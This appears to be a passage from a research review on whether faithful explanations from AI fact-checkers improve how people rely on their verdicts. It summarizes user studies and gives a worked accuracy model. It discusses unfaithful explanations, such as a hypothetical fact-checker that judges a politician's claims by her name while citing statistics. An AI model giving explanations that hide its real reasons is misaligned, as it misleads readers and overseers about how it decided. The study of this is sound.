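The model wrote some ordinary justifications before the headline, so they could have influenced it, and others afterwards, so they could not. People ranked the two kinds about equally when the model had no earlier headlines by the same journalist to draw on (p = 0.53). When it did, they preferred the justifications written afterwards. Their rankings therefore probably didn't depend on whether the stated reasons had produced the headline.

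### Reasoning with a planted defect

Park, Deng and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, revised 2026). Each of 800 US crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

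GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers checked that it was clean, meaning that it had no gaps, contradictions or invented details. They left some of it alone and damaged the rest in one of three ways:

- an omission, which removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join
- a contradiction, which reversed a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one
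- an invented detail, which appeared in neither the picture nor the description

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers wrongly reported an error in clean reasoning 15.5% of the time, so some of those who reported errors in damaged reasoning were presumably guessing too. Contradictions and invented details raised the rate of reported errors by just over 50 percentage points compared with clean reasoning, while omissions raised it by only 24.

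People noticed many of these defects and trusted the system less when they did. Participants who saw damaged reasoning and reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed the error gave 3.12, almost the same as for clean reasoning. Kim and colleagues' participants were also somewhat less willing to accept GPT-4o's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

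But those participants had to notice the contradiction themselves. Park and colleagues asked about errors directly, before asking about agreement and trust, so someone skimming a fact-check would probably notice errors less often than their participants did. The invented details were also easier to catch than many in a fact-check would be, because participants could compare them with the picture.

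### Why omissions are harder to catch

When an explanation omits a step, readers have no specific text to identify as wrong. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, as speakers often leave out a premise that everyone shares. In that case, readers supply the premise without asking whether it is true.

The wording of the question may also have mattered, since someone who spots a missing step might reasonably answer that the reasoning contains no "factual or logical error". Wording had a large effect when the researchers tested AI judges on the same reasoning. With a general question about errors, the judge caught 31% of omissions. With definitions of the three defects, it caught 79% and raised no more false alarms. When prompted to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but also reported errors in half of the clean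 reasoning. A more specific question might help human readers too, but the researchers didn't test this.

Park and colleagues examined reasoning by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that omissions were also the most common defect. GPT-5.2 classified the defects, and two people checked a sample. If the same pattern holds for fact-checks, their most common defect will be the kind readers are worst at noticing.

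It is less certain how often people miss an omission and still rely on the reasoning. The paper reports that 27.5% of participants shown reasoning with an omission didn't notice it and still rated their agreement or trust highly. But an appendix gives 42% for correct verdicts and 35% for wrong ones, which can't average 27.5%. All these figures are well above the rates for contradictions and invented details, which range from 9% to 14.5%.

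### Disagreement with the verdict

Park and colleagues made half of the verdicts match the label in a collection of moral scenarios and half contradict it. Comparing the two halves shows how much the verdict affected people's view of the reasoning. Across all participants, trust in the system correlated with agreement (r = 0.82).

| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict correct | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Trust, verdict correct | Trust, verdict wrong |
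|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, whether or not the researchers had planted any, but they weren't much better at telling damaged reasoning from clean. A contradiction raised error reports by 51 points when the verdict was correct and by 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the increases were 27 and 21 points.

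The participants may have been reasonable. A verdict counted as "correct" if it matched the label, and the labels record a consensus on moral questions, not facts that anyone could look up. A participant who thinks the conclusion is wrong may well assume that the reasoning contains an error, even if each sentence is fine.

The verdict also affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. People trusted a system that invented a detail but reached the correct verdict (3.02) more than one with clean reasoning and a wrong verdict (1.97). Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict. Readers who notice an error should trust the system less, so some of the weak negative correlation between trust and reporting errors (r = −0.45) is desirable, although Park and colleagues treat it as part of the problem.

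Most people have opinions about moral situations before they read any reasoning. Someone checking an unfamiliar statistic has no prior opinion about it, so an unwelcome verdict is less likely to make them suspicious. Someone checking a political claim may have a strong opinion, and would probably look hardest for errors in explanations for verdicts they dislike.

### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how sure the reasoning sounded, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to a hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" to a confident one.

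| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced reports of an error but hardly changed agreement or trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

Park and colleagues interpret this as people examining confident reasoning less critically, with the largest effect on omissions. The size of the effect is unclear because the percentages in this table seem to include clean reasoning. They average about 46%, which is closer to the share of all reasoning in which participants reported errors (48%) than to the share of damaged reasoning alone (58%). Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some real detections.

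Even so, the finding matters for automated fact-checkers, since a developer can change how certain an explanation sounds without changing how it was produced or how reliable the verdict is. Hedging every explanation wouldn't solve the problem, because readers would get the same warning about correct verdicts as wrong ones.

### Unfaithful explanations with no visible defect

All three defects that Park and colleagues studied make the reasoning less sound, and a careful reader could in principle find them by comparing the sentences with one another and with the picture. Neither this experiment nor Danry and colleagues' analysis of logical validity in headline explanations tested whether people notice when the stated reasons aren't the real ones.

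An explanation can omit the model's real reason and still be a complete argument. The invented fact-checker judged Ada Marsh's claims by who was speaking, but its explanations argued from statistics. A reader who looks for a missing premise in them won't find one, because the statistical argument is complete without the speaker's name.

Training readers to spot bad arguments wouldn't help here. They would reject a faithful explanation that the verdict depended on the speaker, but they would still accept the tidy, unfaithful explanation about statistics.

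Park and colleagues describe their clean reasoning as "faithful and coherent", but they checked it only against the picture, the description and their list of defects. Every scenario had clean reasoning for both verdicts, so GPT-4V presumably wrote some of it to fit a verdict the researchers had chosen. When the verdict was correct, only 4% of people reported an error in the clean version. That is a good result for noticing defects, but it isn't evidence that readers can recognise faithful reasoning.

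### Guessing which steps mattered

To find out whether people can tell what influenced a model, researchers have to measure that influence and compare it with what people believe. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) did this with the text that two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving simple maths problems. Both models solved every problem correctly.

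The researchers used a removal test:

1. They split the reasoning into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted a single earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again.
3. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. If the meaning had clearly changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions for 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the reasoning up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the one that had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

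People scored 29.0% on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI. Pooling people's answers helped modestly, with the most popular choice being right on 40% of the questions (42% according to the paper's abstract).

Some questions were easy. When the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", most people correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16". Other questions had answers that hardly anyone would expect. In a problem about discounted glasses, DeepSeek-R1 worked out a total and then wrote the target, "Wait, is that right?" Deleting the opening words, "Okay, let's see", changed the target, and the model went straight on to state the total. Deleting the step that calculated the discount, which was the most popular choice, didn't change the target.

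This example also shows that a sentence can matter to the reasoning and still fail the removal test because another sentence contains the same information. The discounted price appears again in later steps, so the model could still use it without the first mention. Levy and colleagues asked participants which sentence the model couldn't do without, not just which one was relevant. The questions were therefore fair, but a low score doesn't mean that people misunderstood how the model solved the problem.

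The test also doesn't measure how strongly a sentence influenced the target. The models always chose the most likely next word, so if two continuations were almost equally likely, deleting a few unimportant words could change which one they produced.

People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. A score that low suggests that Qwen's questions often contained a wrong option that looked better than the right one. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could have moved the averages considerably.

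Levy and colleagues call the result a "universal failure" and argue that nobody should take reasoning text at face value. Their evidence for the second claim is good, at least for these two models. It is weaker for fact-checkers, because their readers want to know which document or fact decided the verdict, not why the model checked its arithmetic. Researchers could use the same method to study that question by removing one piece of evidence at a time, seeing whether the verdict changes, and asking readers to predict the result.

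### Explanations from a model that didn't give the answer

Readers may even prefer an explanation that can't be faithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, DeepSeek-R1 answered difficult science and maths questions from an Indian entrance exam, and high school graduates judged whether its answers were right. One group saw R1's own reasoning text, and another saw an explanation by DeepSeek-V3, a different model that had to argue for R1's answer, with 25 people in each group.

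| What people saw | Helped them understand how the AI reached its answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's own reasoning text | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that text | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

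V3 didn't produce the answers and had no access to R1's calculations. Yet people said in 83% of cases that V3's explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own text. They may have meant only that V3's explanation was clear, and text that a model writes for its own use can be hard to follow. R1's text isn't necessarily faithful either. But a developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones showed how the system worked would choose V3's.

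The researchers call both kinds of explanation "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't quite support this. When people saw only the answer, they accepted correct answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points with V3's argument and 21 with R1's reasoning, the same as when people saw arguments for and against. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so these differences are uncertain.

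People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether R1's answer was right. When they found its reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged the answer correct 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were right.

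## When a faithful explanation would improve reliance

The case for faithful explanations assumes only that they would show readers the model's real reasons and that readers could tell when those reasons are bad. It doesn't require readers to tell whether an explanation is faithful, which they can seldom do.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation shows the model's real reason for its verdict.
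2. Bad reasons lie behind wrong verdicts more often than behind correct ones.
3. Readers recognise a bad reason when they see it.
4. Readers who recognise a bad reason reject the verdict.

If all four premises hold, readers will reject a larger share of wrong verdicts than of correct ones, but any of the premises can fail. The law students who refused to trust the bail model after reading its real rules behaved much as we would expect from this argument.

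An explanation may show only part of the real reason. Even CLUE, which uses measurements from inside the model, produced explanations that were only slightly faithful. Some reasons may not fit into readable text, for example if a verdict results from thousands of small influences.

Bad reasons may also be an unreliable sign of a wrong verdict. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a program that calls a film review positive because the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme. Those are credible reasons, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Similarly, a fact-checker that relies on last year's official statistics could have a good reason for an outdated verdict. Models can also be right for a bad reason, like the fact-checker that called the claim about the Morrow Ferry bridge true because it named an exact year. Yao's master's thesis, *How XAI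 Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), cites research by Morrison and colleagues (2025) showing that whether an explanation is correct can vary independently of whether the prediction is correct.

Readers often lack the knowledge to recognise a bad reason. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people weigh an AI's output against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the subject, experience with the task or a sense of familiar patterns. Someone reading about an unfamiliar claim may have none of these. Readers are also bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out.

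Finally, people may see a bad reason and accept the verdict anyway. Fok and Weld suggest that people often find it easier to explain away a conflict between an explanation and their intuitions. Rejecting the verdict isn't always right either, as a numerical example shows.

### When spotting bad reasons makes readers less accurate

Suppose a fact-checker is right 80% of the time. A reader accepts each verdict unless they spot a bad reason for it, and then they choose the opposite answer. The fact-checker relies on bad reasons for 60% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its correct ones, and faithful explanations reveal all of them.

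Suppose 200 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, 120 of them for bad reasons, and 80 of the 800 correct verdicts also rest on bad reasons. A reader who spots 70% of the bad reasons rejects 84 wrong verdicts and 56 correct ones. That reader gets 28 more right answers than someone who accepts every verdict, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82.8%. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

| Explanations | Correct verdicts with bad reasons | Bad reasons spotted | Accepts correct verdicts | Accepts wrong verdicts | Gap | Reader's accuracy |
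|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reasons | 10% or 30% | None | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80.0% |
| Faithful | 10% | 20% | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 80.8% |
| Faithful | 10% | 70% | 93% | 58% | 35 points | 82.8% |
| Faithful | 30% | 70% | 79% | 58% | 21 points | 71.6% |

The reader in the bottom row is more selective than someone who accepts every verdict, but less accurate. Correct verdicts are four times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting even a modest share of the correct ones lowers accuracy considerably.

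More generally, let p be the system's accuracy, w the share of wrong verdicts with bad reasons, c the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons, and s the share of bad reasons that the reader spots. Then

reader's accuracy = p + s × [(1 − p) × w − p × c].

Faithful explanations help this reader only if w/c is greater than p/(1 − p). If the system is right 80% of the time, bad reasons must be more than four times as common behind wrong verdicts as behind correct ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. With the original rates of 60% and 10%, the benefit disappears once the system is right more than about 86% of the time. Getting better at spotting bad reasons makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change these thresholds.

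When 10% of correct verdicts have bad reasons behind them, a verdict with a bad reason is right 40% of the time, so rejecting it makes sense. When 30% do, such a verdict is right two times out of three, so the reader should accept it despite the bad reason. Fok and Weld argue that people rely on an AI appropriately when they follow whoever is more likely to be right, whatever the outcome. By that standard, the reader in the bottom row makes a mistake with every rejection, even when the rejected verdict is wrong.

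The example also assumes that readers never mistake a good reason for a bad one. If they made that mistake more than about 4% of the time, the 2.8-point gain would disappear. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported errors in 15.5% of error-free reasoning. At that rate, accuracy would fall from 82.8% to about 73%.

The argument works better if readers treat a bad reason as a prompt to check the claim rather than as proof that the verdict is wrong. Suppose their own checks are right 90% of the time. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, they would check about a quarter of the claims and reach 85.9% accuracy instead of 71.6%. Checking the same number of claims at random would give 82.5%. Faithful explanations could therefore help people decide which claims to check, even when a bad reason is weak evidence against a verdict.

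### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld think that faithfulness matters little when someone is making a single decision. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says so. That sentence settles the question, however the AI reached its answer. By contrast, highlighting the praise in the film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, even if those words determined the AI's output. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain mathematical problems, which can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

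On this account, an unfaithful explanation can help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but others can use it to check whether the answer is right. Similarly, if a fact-checker answers "true" by default and then quotes the county record, a reader can open the record and confirm the date. A faithful explanation may offer nothing to check. For example, a printout of every number inside a large statistical model would be faithful, but almost no one could use it.

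Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, they judged whether the explanation made verification possible and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but people also achieved this with only the AI's answer and confidence | 3 |
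| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern fits Fok and Weld's account perfectly, but they were reviewing published results, so they could know how an experiment had turned out when they classified its explanations. The tasks also differed between the failures and the successes. Of the 21 failures, 17 used displays of which features had mattered, often for predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers. The table therefore can't show whether adding faithful reasons to checkable evidence would help.

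Beating both the person and the AI is also a high standard. An explanation could help people reject more wrong verdicts without meeting it.

Some of the evidence Fok and Weld cite is more relevant to faithfulness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) and Bell and colleagues (2022) studied models simple enough for people to understand directly. According to Fok and Weld, people made no better decisions with these models than with opaque models that came with approximate explanations.

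A more recent result also fits their account. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players could compare those clues with the question.

Fact-checking partly suits this approach. When Warren and colleagues pressed professional fact-checkers about how they decide on a verdict, the fact-checkers pointed to the evidence. But some organisations, such as Full Fact in the UK and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish verdicts as one or more sentences instead of a label, and a verdict can depend on judgement as well as facts, for example on whether a claim is misleading. Fok and Weld expect explanations to help less with questions of judgement because no document can settle them.

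Even with factual claims, a check may show that the explanation is unsound without showing whether the verdict is correct. A reader who finds that a quotation is invented, for example, still has to research the claim from scratch.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

A checkable explanation helps only if people check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They are more likely to check if the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves.

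The researchers tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people from Prolific, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted route to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

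In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The paper gives the difference as 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route (95% interval about 2.4 to 16 times).

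The other experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for being right:

- Written directions ("left, up, right...") led to more over-reliance than highlighted routes. They were no better than the suggestion alone.
- When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be several percent.
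- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer, instead of 1 cent, reduced over-reliance among 114 people.
- In a final experiment with 76 people, those who compared the two formats were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes than for written directions.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But the researchers designed the mazes so that the suggested route crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. If the fact-checker in the worked example had flaws this revealing, a reader who spotted 70% of them would reach 94% accuracy. Real fact-checkers, however, can reach correct verdicts for bad reasons and wrong ones for convincing reasons.

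The experiments didn't test faithfulness either, because the AI was simulated and had no reasoning for the route to reflect. People only needed to see that the route was impossible.

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies with a task closer to fact-checking, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early without reporting the figures. They suggest that the highlights saved little work because people could easily skim for the answer, even in the harder version with five paragraphs.

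Checking a claim against longer documents takes more effort, so explanations can help more. But verifying an explanation may still take time, even if it is quick to read. Si and colleagues' participants saved no time when they had GPT-3.5's explanations as well as the passages to check them against.

In the Stanford HAI article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that people can check much more easily than they can do the task. "Maybe we need to build some," she adds.

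### What readers can't learn from checking one answer

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can and can't do, and that developers and auditors may need such explanations. This allows a strong counterargument, because many people will use a fact-checker repeatedly and can't check every verdict.

Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers recognise those conditions and set the exposure by hand. A reader who knew which kinds of claims a fact-checker tends to get wrong could likewise check only those.

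Readers may not learn when a fact-checker will fail just by checking its verdicts. Consider the fact-checker that cites official statistics but actually judges the invented politician Ada Marsh's claims by her name. A reader who checked 20 of its verdicts on her claims could expect to find about 19 correct and might reasonably stop checking, without knowing that more of the verdicts would be wrong if she became more careful. A faithful explanation of the first verdict would have revealed the problem, even though that verdict was probably correct.

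Sun similarly warns in her thesis that unfaithful explanations may hide how a model fails. A reader who kept checking would still catch the errors, as Fok and Weld could answer, but people open few of the sources they could check, and a warning about where to look is most useful to readers who rarely check.

It is less clear whether ordinary readers would learn this from faithful explanations. For example, Mohseni and colleagues' keyword heatmaps didn't help people predict the detector's verdicts.

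People can also learn from a system's record where it fails. In Gor and colleagues' trivia game, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game this way than they would have by leaving the AI on, and those eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. Teams muted the AIs more on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music. In another part of the game, where people and AIs worked out answers together, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

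These players didn't need faithful explanations, but they learned whether the AIs had been right. They also tended to react late, and 73% of muting decisions came after the best moment, by which time the AI might already have lost them points. Readers of fact-checks rarely find out whether a verdict was right, so they would benefit more from seeing the system's real reasons.

### The missing experiment

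Testing the argument directly would require an experiment that measures both how faithful a fact-checker's explanations are and how people rely on its verdicts. A single query of one preprint archive found no such experiment published since January 2025, but a search this narrow may have missed one.

Warren and colleagues tested people's reliance on a fact-checker, and Sun and colleagues separately measured the faithfulness of explanations.

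Yao's thesis also comes close to testing whether faithful explanations improve reliance. Participants judged whether short news items were true before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw words highlighted by SHAP, one of the methods whose displays Lim and Perrault imitated. After seeing the advice, both groups agreed with it about 61% of the time when it was wrong. The highlights came from a real model, but Yao didn't measure or vary their faithfulness, and each group saw only a modest number of wrong predictions.

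*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), on tailoring fact-checking explanations to different readers, is less relevant here than the name of its "fidelity auditor" might suggest. The auditor is a set of instructions for checking whether an explanation preserves the verdict's meaning, has support in the evidence and attributes its sources accurately. It allows explanations of the same verdict to rest on different evidence, and doesn't check which evidence led to the verdict. An explanation could therefore pass even if its reasons had nothing to do with how the system decided.

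Part of the missing experiment wouldn't need any readers. Researchers could change the evidence or the speaker's name to find out what a fact-checker's verdicts depend on, then ask people who don't know which verdicts are correct to rate those reasons as good or bad. This would show how much more often wrong verdicts have bad reasons than correct verdicts do. If the system was right 80% of the time and wrong verdicts were less than four times as likely to have bad reasons, readers couldn't gain by rejecting every verdict with a bad reason, however faithful the explanations were. They could still gain by checking those verdicts first.
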